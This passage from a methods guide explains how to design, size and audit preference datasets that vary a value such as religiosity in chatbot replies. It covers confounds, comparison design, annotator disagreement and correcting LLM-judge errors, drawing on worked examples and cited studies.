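A dataset builder can usually hold length constant without losing anything of interest. Knowing what to do is harder when changing one value also changes another. Making a reply more religious may also make it more deferential to parents and more concerned with community. Annotators may care about each of these, and a choice between two replies doesn't show which one mattered.

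Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to deal with this in *Hummer*. They proposed a measure of conflict between the dimensions of a dataset. To calculate it, they trained a reward model on all the data, trained copies of it further on one dimension at a time, and averaged the squares of any falls in accuracy on the other dimensions. The result was 85 for HH-RLHF and 67 for UltraFeedback. They then had GPT-4 identify 37 dimensions in a sample of UltraFeedback pairs and reduce them to six that conflicted less: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. They assigned each pair to the dimension on which its two responses differed most, and conflict fell to 14.

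This shows that training on one of the six dimensions did little damage to the others, but the responses in a pair could still differ in more than one way. For example, a pair assigned to empathy could also differ in depth. Because the method sorts existing pairs without changing their text, it can't separate two values that always occur together.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) observe in *From Weights to Words* that any two options differ in many ways. Someone who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard preference model gives that difference less weight. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each option, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and score the options on them. They then fitted each person's preferences using only those dimensions.

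In experiments with about 450 people each, who made 20 choices apiece, this predicted further choices better than using the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run such an experiment on chatbot responses, but they measured how much the dimensions overlapped. Their independence score is 1 if a dimension is unrelated to the others and approaches 0 if the others make it redundant. It averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 0.54 for chatbot responses. Nearly half the variation in a typical dimension of chatbot responses, such as clarity or depth, was therefore predictable from the other dimensions. Those dimensions mostly concern style, so overlap between moral values could be larger or smaller.

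The most direct way to separate two values is to write responses that combine them differently. For religion and parental authority, a user who disagrees with their mother about a job could get four replies:

| | Defer to the parent | Decide for yourself |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | Honour your mother, as your faith teaches, and follow her advice. | Pray about it, then follow your conscience even if she disagrees. |
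| Secular | She raised you and knows you well, so follow her advice. | Weigh up her reasons and yours, then make your own decision. |

Comparisons within a column measure preferences about religion, and those within a row measure preferences about authority. Some combinations will sound forced. If a builder can't write a natural version of one, they should report a preference for the combination of values without attributing it to either value.

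Annotators can also help by explaining which difference mattered. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, some participants could correct the model's guesses about why they had chosen an option. Corrections on a five-level scale improved predictions by a further 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Accepting or removing each guess improved them by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films, although participants still preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. People may therefore endorse an explanation of their choices that doesn't help predict those choices.

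### When tone is part of the value

*Hummer* treats tone and empathy as things to teach, whereas a builder studying religion might treat both as confounds. But matching replies on features like these may remove part of the value being studied. A devout person may want reverence in a reply about death, and formality may be part of showing respect to a parent. If the builder gives both replies the same tone, the religious one may no longer be what religious people would have wanted, and annotators' indifference to it would reveal little about their values.

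The objection is good for tone, weaker for length, and very weak for quality, since few people think bad writing is part of tradition. A difference in tone is arguably part of the value if people who hold the value would write that way themselves, but it is a confound if it comes from the generating model's habits, such as lecturing when it plays a traditionalist. People who hold the value can judge this better than the dataset's builder, who can show them a few replies and ask whether the tone sounds right.

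Even then, the builder may want to know how much of a preference depends on tone. To find out, they could prepare two versions of some pairs, one with each reply in its natural tone and one with the tones matched, and randomly assign annotators to a version. If the religious reply wins 60% of the natural pairs and 52% of the matched ones, most of its advantage depends on tone. A developer deciding how a model should write to religious users would care about the 60%, since those users would receive the whole reply, while a researcher studying whether people prefer religious advice as such would care more about the 52%.

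## Arranging the comparisons and setting the sample size

Once the responses are ready, the builder decides which ones annotators will see together, who will judge them and how many choices to collect. Market researchers face the same decisions when they ask people to choose between hypothetical products, and much of their advice applies here.

### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose that two responses differ only in the value, by a gap of Δ. In the linear model, an annotator then chooses A with probability p = sigmoid(w·Δ). Let y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is

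y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to w is Δ·(y − p). The variance of this slope is called the Fisher information, and it measures how much a choice narrows down w. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), so

information = Δ² × p(1 − p).

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the same formula for multiple features. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and the standard error of the estimated weight is about one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires total information of about 100.

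If w is 1, 73% of choices between the two poles go to the favoured one. A full-gap pair then carries 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 units of information, so the builder needs about 509 of them. A half-gap pair carries 0.25 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.059 units, so the builder needs about 1,702. If only 15% of the pairs have a full gap and the rest have none, the builder needs about 3,391 pairs in total.

A smaller gap is sometimes better, however. If w is 4, 98% of choices at full gap go the same way, so the builder learns little from another one. At half the gap the figure is 88%, and each pair carries about 1.5 times as much information (0.026 against 0.018). Shen and colleagues compare this to matching a world chess champion against a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

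A comparison is most informative when w·Δ is about 2.4, where 92% of choices go one way. If w is below 2.4, even the full gap is too small to reach that point, so the full gap is best. A half-gap pair beats a full-gap pair only when w exceeds about 3.3. Most builders should therefore start with full gaps and add smaller ones if a trial shows near-unanimous choices. They should check each individual's choices as well as the group's, since a group that splits evenly may consist of two camps that each choose the same way every time.

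### Designing for several features at once

In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) discuss four principles for deciding which product descriptions to show together. Applied to responses, they are:

- Level balance: each position on an axis appears equally often.
- Orthogonality: features vary independently of one another, so that religious replies are no more deferential than secular ones.
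- Minimal overlap: responses shown together share as few positions as possible, since a shared position reveals nothing about that feature.
- Utility balance: the responses shown together are about equally attractive, so the choice isn't a foregone conclusion.

Researchers had usually designed such studies as if every weight were zero. Huber and Zwerina instead used rough guesses at the weights to make the options more evenly matched. In five designs, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The savings were smaller but still substantial when the guesses were badly wrong.

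With a single value axis, utility balance conflicts with minimal overlap, because two responses of equal quality can be more evenly matched only by shrinking the gap between them on that axis. Making the more popular response worse would also balance the pair, but it would bring back the quality confound. With two axes, the builder can set one value against the other. Suppose annotators like both religious replies and replies that favour independence, with a weight of 2 on each. Their choices will then split evenly between a religious reply that defers to a parent and a secular one that favours independence.

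Such trade-offs can't be the whole dataset. They reveal only the difference between the two weights, which would be the same if annotators cared about neither value. D-optimality is a way of finding a good mixture. Each comparison adds to an information matrix, and a D-optimal design maximises the matrix's determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. For 100 comparisons in this example:

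| Mixture of comparisons | Determinant | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on religion alone, 50 on independence alone | 28 | 0.44 |
| A third each on religion, independence and the trade-off | 71 | 0.41 |
| 100 trade-offs | 0 | Can't be estimated |

The gain in precision is modest here, and it depends on guessing the weights roughly right. A small trial can supply the guesses.

### Picking pairs from a larger pool

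Generating responses costs less than labelling them, so a builder can produce many and pay people to judge only the most useful pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) show how to choose these pairs before collecting any labels, which suits projects that send comparisons to annotators in one batch. For models trained with DPO, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best achievable one. Both bounds depend on the chosen pairs through one information matrix, so the builder can pick pairs to improve that matrix. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's HH data, their method needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

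The pool consists of independent draws from the starting model, so this method would not supply responses at a pole that the model rarely expresses. The method is also designed to improve the model's overall performance, which may depend much more on clarity or accuracy than on religion. A builder studying one value should include each response's position on that value in the features and check how many of the selected pairs differ in it.

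Other methods select pairs in rounds, retraining the reward model after each. This is called active learning. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, and two rules from classical experimental design did best and were the most stable. The information formula helps explain why simpler rules can fail:

- Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. Two equally good secular replies have a predicted split of exactly 50–50, so this rule may favour pairs with no value gap.
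- Maximum-difference sampling picks the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. If annotators feel strongly, these are the pairs on which everyone agrees.
- Some optimal designs use the feature differences and leave out p(1 − p). *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that such a design isn't guaranteed to be optimal. With a weight of 4 it would choose full gaps when smaller ones are better.

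Adapting the questions to each person's earlier answers can also bias the results. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) studied popular market-research software that uses a respondent's earlier answers to make each new pair of options as evenly matched as possible. Some pairs look evenly matched only because of errors in those answers, and the software tends to select these pairs. In a simulation with 1,000 respondents, it overestimated a true feature weight of 10 by 18% and one of 100 by 12%, which makes minor features look relatively more important than they are.

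Hauser and Toubia judge the bias to be modest in most cases. It concerns questions about how strongly someone prefers an option, so it could affect preference datasets that use a strength scale. They recommend plain choices as one way to reduce it. A simple precaution is to choose the pairs using a trial with one group of people and then show those pairs to a different group.

### Pairs, sets of four and rankings

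The information in a choice among several responses is the variance of their positions on the axis, with each response weighted by its probability of being chosen. For a pair, this reduces to the formula above. The table compares pairs to a set of four responses, one religious, one balanced and two secular. Sets like this are common when the default response leans secular.

| What each annotator does | Number needed if w = 1 | Number needed if w = 4 |
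|---|---|---|
| Chooses from a full-gap pair | 509 | 5,662 |
| Chooses from a half-gap pair | 1,702 | 3,810 |
| Chooses a favourite from the set of four | 549 | 1,916 |
| Ranks all four | 260 | 1,012 |

These figures are all for a standard error of 0.1, which is stricter than most builders need when the weight is as large as 4.

If w is 1, picking a favourite from four reveals slightly less about this axis than choosing from a full-gap pair, and requires twice as much reading. If w is 4, sets of four need half as many judgements as half-gap pairs and about the same amount of reading. Sets of four are therefore a reasonable choice when the builder doesn't know how strongly people feel, isn't sure that each response expresses the intended pole, or wants to study several values at once. For one well-understood axis, pairs are simpler and usually cheaper.

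Rankings come out best in the table, on the assumption that people order their third and fourth choices as carefully as their first. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) found in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that training directly on rankings beat splitting them into pairs, given the same number of training steps. The gain was small. For a model with half a billion parameters, the correlation with the target ranking was 0.113, against 0.100 for pairs. Their rankings came from a reward model, and they kept only those with clear differences between neighbouring responses, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on rankings from tired annotators would work.

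Zhang and colleagues turned each set of four responses in their training experiments into three pairs, matching the chosen response with each of the rejected ones. This works for training, but all three pairs come from a single decision, so an analyst who treated them as independent would get standard errors that are too small. The pairs also don't show how the rejected responses compare with one another.

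The other problem is near-duplicates. The standard model for choices among several options assumes that a new option takes choices from all the others in proportion to their popularity. If people are evenly split between a religious reply and a secular one, adding a second, almost identical secular reply will probably split the secular half, leaving 50%, 25% and 25%. Under the model, each reply would get a third if nobody cared about religion, so fitting the model to these choices would wrongly show a preference for the religious reply, with a weight of about 0.7. Removing near-duplicates before labelling avoids this.

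### Midpoints, defaults, order and "neither"

A dataset that contains only the two poles can't show whether people prefer something in between. If everyone prefers a balanced reply, they may split evenly between the religious and secular ones, which would look like indifference. Similarly, in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, an average score of 0.5 could belong to someone who always chose the balanced reply or to someone who chose each pole half the time. Including a balanced response in perhaps a quarter of the comparisons lets the analyst test whether appeal rises steadily along the axis or peaks in the middle.

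The default response can serve as a baseline even if it appears in only a random half of the sets. The analyst can use those sets to measure how often people prefer it, and the other half avoid the imbalance it causes. The analyst can also give the default its own term in the model, so that a preference for its style isn't counted as a preference for secular values.

People may favour whichever response they read first. If the religious reply always comes first, this preference adds to its estimated weight, just as a length difference would. The builder should therefore randomise the order and record it, which also lets them estimate the effect of position.

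The order of the prompts matters too. Annotators for Community Alignment began with the fixed prompts before moving on to their own. If their choices differ between the two kinds, the cause could be the prompts, practice or fatigue. Mixing the two kinds in random order would separate the effect of the prompts from the other two.

"Neither" can mean that the annotator finds two responses equally good or that both are unacceptable, so it is better to offer these as separate answers. An "equally good" answer distinguishes real indifference from a weak preference. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, consider such ties worth studying. An "unacceptable" answer shows the builder that the set lacks what the person wanted.

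But annotators may use either answer to avoid a difficult choice, and choices about values are often difficult. One solution is to require a choice every time, then ask whether the annotator would be content to receive the chosen response. The builder then keeps every comparison and learns which sets had no satisfactory response.

### Who judges which comparisons

The sample sizes so far assume that all annotators have the same weight. If half of them have a weight of 2 and the other half have a weight of −2, their pooled choices look like indifference. When each annotator makes only one choice, no analysis can tell this disagreement from real indifference, however many annotators take part.

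A second choice by the same person can help distinguish indifference from a preference for either pole. Someone who doesn't care will pick the same pole twice 50% of the time, while someone with a weight of 2 or −2 will do so 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. The dataset therefore needs several choices from each annotator, linked by an identifier. This can be an arbitrary number, so it needn't reveal who anyone is.

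*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), was an early demonstration with language models. Their method infers a description of a user from a few of that user's choices and feeds it to the reward model. To test it, they built a dataset from UltraFeedback, which scores responses on several qualities. One simulated user always chose the more helpful response, and another always chose the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues dropped the pairs on which the users agreed or had no preference. A standard reward model then predicted the choices with 49.8% accuracy, no better than guessing, while their method reached 74.8%.

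The filtering nearly guaranteed that the standard model would fail, since a model that can't distinguish between two users can't match both users' preferences when they always disagree. A second dataset, about pets, shows why the filtering was useful. Two simulated users agreed on the best and worst animals but ranked the middle two differently. The standard model scored 94.9% on all pairs but only 63.3% on those where the users disagreed, so a builder who looked only at the overall score would have missed most of the problem.

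With real people, the builder has to run a trial to learn which pairs they disagree on. It makes sense to include more of these pairs, but dropping all the others would exaggerate how much people disagree and leave out what nearly everyone wants. Poddar and colleagues also used their method to select the questions, which halved the number needed to adapt to a user. That test used simulated robots and mazes, so the saving may differ for chatbots.

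Different annotators also need to judge some of the same candidate sets. If only one person sees each prompt, their choice of a religious reply might reflect their values or something about those particular replies. Overlap separates the two, which is why the Community Alignment prompts with ten or more annotators are valuable. Ten people still give only a rough estimate for any one prompt, with a standard error of 16 percentage points on an even split. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, about 1,000 people per country judged each prompt, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

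Publishing only a majority vote or an average discards information about how annotators disagreed. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, originally included only the average of its annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

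*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses D-optimality to choose both the comparison and the annotator. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but a builder should still assign a good share of the comparisons at random so that groups remain comparable.

When people differ, the number of annotators matters more than the number of comparisons each one makes. With weights of 2 and −2, about 400 people are needed to estimate the average weight with a standard error of 0.1, even if each answers an unlimited number of questions. With 30 full-gap comparisons each, about 430 are needed. Doubling the comparisons to 60 each would reduce that by only about 15 people, though it would give a more precise estimate of each person's weight.

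In the religious-secular dataset planned earlier, both poles have a ready answer to 700 of the 1,000 prompts. The builder could recruit 430 annotators, show all of them the same 10 of these prompts, and give each person another 20 drawn at random from the remaining 690, for a total of 12,900 comparisons. About 12 annotators would judge each of the 690 prompts, and any two annotators could be compared directly on the 10 shared prompts.

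A few extra comparisons should have an obvious answer, to test whether people are paying attention rather than to measure their values. During training for Community Alignment, 9.4% of the tasks were of this kind. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and the four responses were an essay, a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a cruise. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more of these tasks.

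## Checking the variation before collecting labels

A model told to write one religious reply and one secular reply won't always do so. To check whether the replies differ as intended, the dataset builder can hand-code a few hundred and have a language model score the rest.

### Testing a judge on hand-coded pairs

A judge is a model that reads two responses and picks the one that expresses a value more strongly. Zhang and colleagues built two judges from GPT-4o. Each read the prompt, both responses and a paragraph defining the axis. Each judged every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because models often favour a response based on whether it comes first or second.

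| | Judge for the survey of 21 models | Judge for the training experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What it compared | A model's response with a fixed balanced one | Any two responses to the same prompt |
| If the two orders conflicted | The more confident verdict counted | The pair counted as a tie |
| Could it choose a tie directly? | No | Yes |
| Test material | The hand-labelled survey responses | 120 hand-labelled pairs on PRISM prompts |
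| Accuracy, traditional or secular-rational | 80–84%, depending on language | 85.8% |
| Accuracy, survival or self-expression | 88–91%, depending on language | 78.3% |

The second judge's figures overstate its agreement with the human coder, because it earned half a point whenever only one of them called a tie. If 60% of the pairs were ties, a judge that always answered "tie" would score 80%. A confusion matrix, which counts each kind of mistake separately, shows whether this is happening. Zhang and colleagues publish one for each source of responses, and other builders should do the same.

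Pairs that hardly differ are harder to judge because small errors can change the verdict. Suppose a judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and picks the correct response with probability sigmoid(4Δ + 0.5) when that response comes first and sigmoid(4Δ − 0.5) when it comes second, where Δ is the value gap. At the full gap (Δ = 1), both verdicts are correct 96% of the time. At a tenth of that gap, the verdicts conflict 51% of the time and are both wrong 15% of the time. It therefore makes sense to count conflicts as ties for ordinary model output, where many pairs have almost no gap. Human coders also find these pairs difficult, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels.

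The test pairs should resemble the pairs in the dataset, including the ties and the irrelevant ones. Two people should code them using the codebook entry, and the judge's instructions should contain the same entry. If the builder adjusts those instructions after seeing the judge's mistakes, they need a fresh set of pairs for the final test.

### Measuring the variation

Once the judge has placed each response on the axis, the builder can summarise the positions in several ways. In the formulas below, a candidate set has K responses at positions v₁ to v_K, where 1 is religious, 0.5 is balanced and 0 is secular.

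| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a pole | Sets with at least one response at the pole ÷ all sets | Whether the set also contains anything to compare with that response |
| Mean value gap | Average of \|vᵢ − vⱼ\| over all pairs in a set | Whether it comes from a few large gaps or many small ones |
| Spread within a prompt | s = √(Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² ÷ (K − 1)), where v̄ is the set's average position | Which positions are present |
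| Share of tied pairs | Pairs with no gap ÷ all pairs | How large the other gaps are, and whether ties are equal or irrelevant |
| Entropy over positions | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of responses at position k | How far apart the positions are |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of text similarities divided by K | The value, unless the similarities reflect it |

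Four possible candidate sets show how the first five measures can disagree:

| Candidate set | Poles covered | Mean gap | Spread | Tied pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four secular | Secular | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Two religious, two balanced | Religious | 0.33 | 0.29 | 33% | 0.69 |
| Two religious, two secular | Both | 0.67 | 0.58 | 33% | 0.69 |
| One religious, one balanced, two secular | Both | 0.58 | 0.48 | 17% | 1.04 |

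Entropy and the share of ties don't distinguish the second set from the third, although the gaps in the third are twice as large. The last set has the highest entropy but less spread than the third. Spread is the most useful of these measures for estimating the weight w. This is because the information in a comparison grows with the squared gap when preferences are not too strong, and the average squared gap is twice the square of the spread. Coverage is easier to act on, since the builder can use it to find which prompts need new responses.

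The builder should calculate each measure separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

Builders often measure the diversity of the text instead, because this needs no judge. The simplest measure is the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct responses a set effectively contains, from 1 if all K responses are identical to K if they have nothing in common. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score because it reflects the whole pattern of similarities. For example, suppose one set of four texts consists of two pairs of duplicates with nothing in common between the pairs, and in another set of four, any two texts have a similarity of 1/3. The average distance is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.0 for the first and 3.5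 for the second. Scores also depend on the embedding model, so they are comparable only when computed with the same one, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out.

Text diversity can rise while value variation disappears. Suppose a set has two religious and two secular condolence notes, all edited from one original, with a pairwise similarity of 0.9. The builder replaces them with four secular replies, about time, friends, counselling and exercise, with a pairwise similarity of 0.6. The Vendi score rises from 1.4 to 2.6, but the mean value gap falls from 0.67 to zero.

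These similarities are invented, but embedding models tend to capture the topic of a text more than its position. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three such models on retrieving arguments for or against a claim. Even with the best model, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved in one test were on the right topic but supported the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, though the model then retrieved more arguments about other claims. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) abandoned embedding similarity as a measure of differing opinions because it was too sensitive to wording.

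Some evidence also favours embeddings. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score matched the majority judgement of human raters about the diversity of sets of proposals 87% of the time. This result may not carry over to religious and secular replies, because different proposals are usually about different things, while these replies may give much the same advice for different reasons.

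One improvement is to embed only the opinions in each response. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, had a language model extract each statement that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out facts, practical instructions and hedging. Human checkers accepted 98.2% of a sample of 398 extracted opinions. On 100 questions from real users, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or adding an instruction to consider diverse perspectives barely changed the spread of opinions. Yao's model wrote each response in a separate call, so this result is consistent with the success of asking for four diverse responses at once.

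For a chosen axis, the dataset should pass or fail based on the judge's scores. The Vendi score is still useful for finding sets of near-duplicates.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes don't cancel out when one kind of response is rare. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge finds a pole that is present in a set, and specificity is the probability that it correctly finds nothing when the pole is absent. If true coverage is C, the judge will on average report

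C × sensitivity + (1 − C) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for C gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

C = (reported coverage + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, a reported coverage of 25% means a true coverage of (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 20%. A reported 12% means 0.02 / 0.75, or about 3%, because this judge would report 10% even if the dataset had no religious replies. Above 40%, the judge underestimates coverage, so a reported 60% means about 67%.

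The corrected figure has its own margin of error, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − C)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + C² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the reported coverage among n sets, q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ hand-coded sets that contain the pole, and q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ sets that don't. Suppose that the judge scores 500 sets and people code 100 of each kind. The corrected 20% then has a 95% interval from about 12% to 28%, and the corrected 3% could be anything from zero to about 11%. When coverage is low, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so it helps to hand-code more sets without the pole. Lee and colleagues suggest coding about ten of each kind first and using the results to divide up the rest.

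Sensitivity and specificity must be measured on the same unit as the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about judges of customer-service conversations. If specificity is 0.90 for a single response and mistakes are independent, a set of four secular responses has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of containing at least one false alarm. The builder should therefore hand-code whole candidate sets when correcting coverage.

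The same arithmetic applies to the 15% coverage that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary sampling, which appears to be uncorrected for judge errors. If their judge wrongly called 4% of secular responses traditional, sets of four secular responses would be enough to produce that figure. Real coverage could therefore be lower, although any traditional responses that the judge missed would raise it. A 4% error rate can't explain the 60% coverage they got by asking for diverse values. The judge would have to have made many more mistakes on those responses.

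A judge's accuracy can depend on where the responses came from. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this score was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying the same correction to two models can therefore produce a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. A builder comparing two ways of generating responses should hand-code a sample from each, and shouldn't read much into a small difference in coverage.

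The responses to one prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes an ordinary margin of error too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole scientific papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's pairs of review comments together, and repeating the correction each time. A dataset builder can resample whole prompts in the same way.

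If the judge reports no religious replies, the formula can't correct the estimate, because the judge may be unable to recognise them. Reading some of the sets gives a direct check. If none of 60 randomly chosen sets contains a religious reply, true coverage is probably below 5%.

### Finding differences nobody planned

A judge looks only for the value in its instructions. The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which Movva and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for whatever else distinguishes the responses. It works as follows:

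1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one list from the other leaves a record of how the two responses in a pair differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to summarise these differences. It is a small neural network that converts each difference into 32 features, keeps only about four of them per pair, and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. With so few features available, it has to find differences that recur across many pairs. A positive value means that the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
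3. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what sets the first response apart, such as "uses emojis".
4. Another model uses that description to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues call the correlation between these labels and the feature's values its fidelity, and they discard the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.

These steps give the measurable preferences without human labels. Once there are labels, a logistic regression gives the expressed preferences by estimating how each feature relates to the choices, holding length constant.

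Movva and colleagues applied the method to the English, mostly subjective conversations in seven datasets. The table gives one common difference from each. The last column shows how much more or less often a response wins when it has the feature, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Features with a usable description | Features that predicted choices | Example (share of pairs) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
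| LMArena | 22 | 7 | Refuses the request (16%) | −31 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (27%) | −25 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question (23%) | −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic (20%) | −14 |
| Reddit (SHP) | 25 | 12 | Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote (20%) | +29 |
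| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | 16 | 7 | Fulfils a harmful request (27%) | −34 |
| Tulu 3, a mixture for training open models | 19 | 15 | Gives a short, minimal reply (42%) | −34 |

Direct answers and structured formatting tended to win across the datasets, but other preferences conflicted. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Combining new comparisons with an existing dataset could therefore weaken or reverse a preference that the new ones were meant to teach.

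The Community Alignment row shows why such an audit matters for a value axis. Spiritual content often lacked practical detail, so the 25-point penalty can't be read as a dislike of spirituality. Responses that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority won 17 points more often. Both features belong near the traditional pole, so a single score for tradition would have combined their opposite effects. The effect of the second feature varied significantly between countries, whereas the earlier survey had found similar distributions of values in all five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this analysis left out conversations in other languages.

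Several results support trusting the features as leads. For 60.4% of 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment, at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's stated reason, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. The features also predicted choices fairly well, averaging 0.672 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Different random starting points and a different embedding model produced similar features on HH-RLHF.

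But the average fidelity was only 0.33, so a short description often misses much of what a feature responds to, and Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before drawing conclusions. With only 32 features, a rare value may not have its own feature. Raising the number to 128 on Community Alignment increased the distinct features from 24 to 72, but also increased repetition. The method also starts from embeddings, so it may overlook opposed positions expressed in similar words, and it can't replace a judge for the chosen axis.

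A builder who already knows which response in each pair is religious can use the features to look for confounds. The builder puts the religious response first in every pair and averages each feature across the pairs. A feature unrelated to religion should average about zero. If "uses narrative prose, not lists" has a clearly positive average, the religious responses contain fewer lists, which could badly distort the results. In Community Alignment, that feature lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points, more than any other feature did.

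### Asking readers whether they notice

Unlike coders and judges, annotators don't know what to look for. If ordinary readers can't see that one reply is more religious, their choices are unlikely to reveal much about their views on religion. Psychologists use a manipulation check to confirm that participants noticed what an experiment varied, and a dataset builder can run one before paying for preference labels.

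A reasonable check uses 100 pairs with the intended gap and 30 pairs without one, mixed in random order. Three people read each pair. They first describe in their own words how the replies differ, then say which is more religious or that there is no difference. Their descriptions may reveal an unwanted difference, such as one reply sounding like a sermon. The pairs without a gap show how often readers report a religious difference only because they were asked about one. The readers should include religious and secular people, since a phrase such as "giving thanks" may sound religious to only one group. They shouldn't take part in the main collection, because they now know what it is about.

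Yao's study included a similar check, with raters who didn't know how the texts had been made. They compared the breadth of viewpoints in 42 matched pairs of texts, one generated from an occupation alone and the other from an occupation with demographic details. In 84 judgements, raters favoured the occupation-only version 38.1% of the time, favoured the version with details 28.6% of the time and found them about the same 32.1% of the time. Among the judgements that favoured one version, the split was 32 to 24, which was not statistically significant. Significance would have required a split of about 36 to 20, even if every judgement were independent. A check of this size can detect an obvious difference but not a subtle one, which is adequate here because a value gap that readers barely notice isn't much use.

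### An example audit

The table applies the whole procedure to an imaginary trial of the religious-secular dataset. The trial has a religious and a secular reply to each of the 700 prompts with a ready answer at both poles, plus the 100 prompts where religion should make no difference. The thresholds are illustrative, and a builder who expects weak preferences or has a small budget should set stricter ones.

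| Check | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity on hand-coded sets | Both at least 0.85 | 0.85 and 0.90 | Pass |
| Coverage of the religious pole, corrected | At least 80% | 75% (reported as 66%) | Fail |
| Coverage of the secular pole, corrected | At least 90% | 96% (reported as 82%) | Pass |
| Religious coverage in the weakest topic, corrected | At least 60% | 45%, in travel and food | Fail |
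| Mean value gap | At least 0.70 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Tied pairs | At most 15% | 10% | Pass |
| Religious content where it doesn't belong, read by hand | At most 5 of 100 prompts | 2 | Pass |
| Religious reply is the longer one | 45–55% of pairs | 52% | Pass |
| Religious reply has fewer lists, among pairs that differ in this | 40–60% of pairs | 71% | Fail |
| Readers pick the religious reply when there is a gap | At least 80% | 86% | Pass |
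| Readers see a religious difference when there is no gap | At most 10% | 7% | Pass |

The builder reads the 100 prompts in the seventh row by hand because a judge with a specificity of 0.90 would wrongly flag about ten of them. The Vendi score has no threshold because its value depends on the embedding model.

Low coverage in travel and food causes two of the failures. The other three topics average 85% coverage, so raising travel and food to 70% would bring the total to 81%. The builder can write new religious replies for those prompts and drop any prompt where no such reply sounds natural. The lists need a separate fix, such as regenerating some pairs with the same format requested for both replies. All new replies must also be audited, since they can introduce new differences.

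## What the variation does to the preferences a model learns

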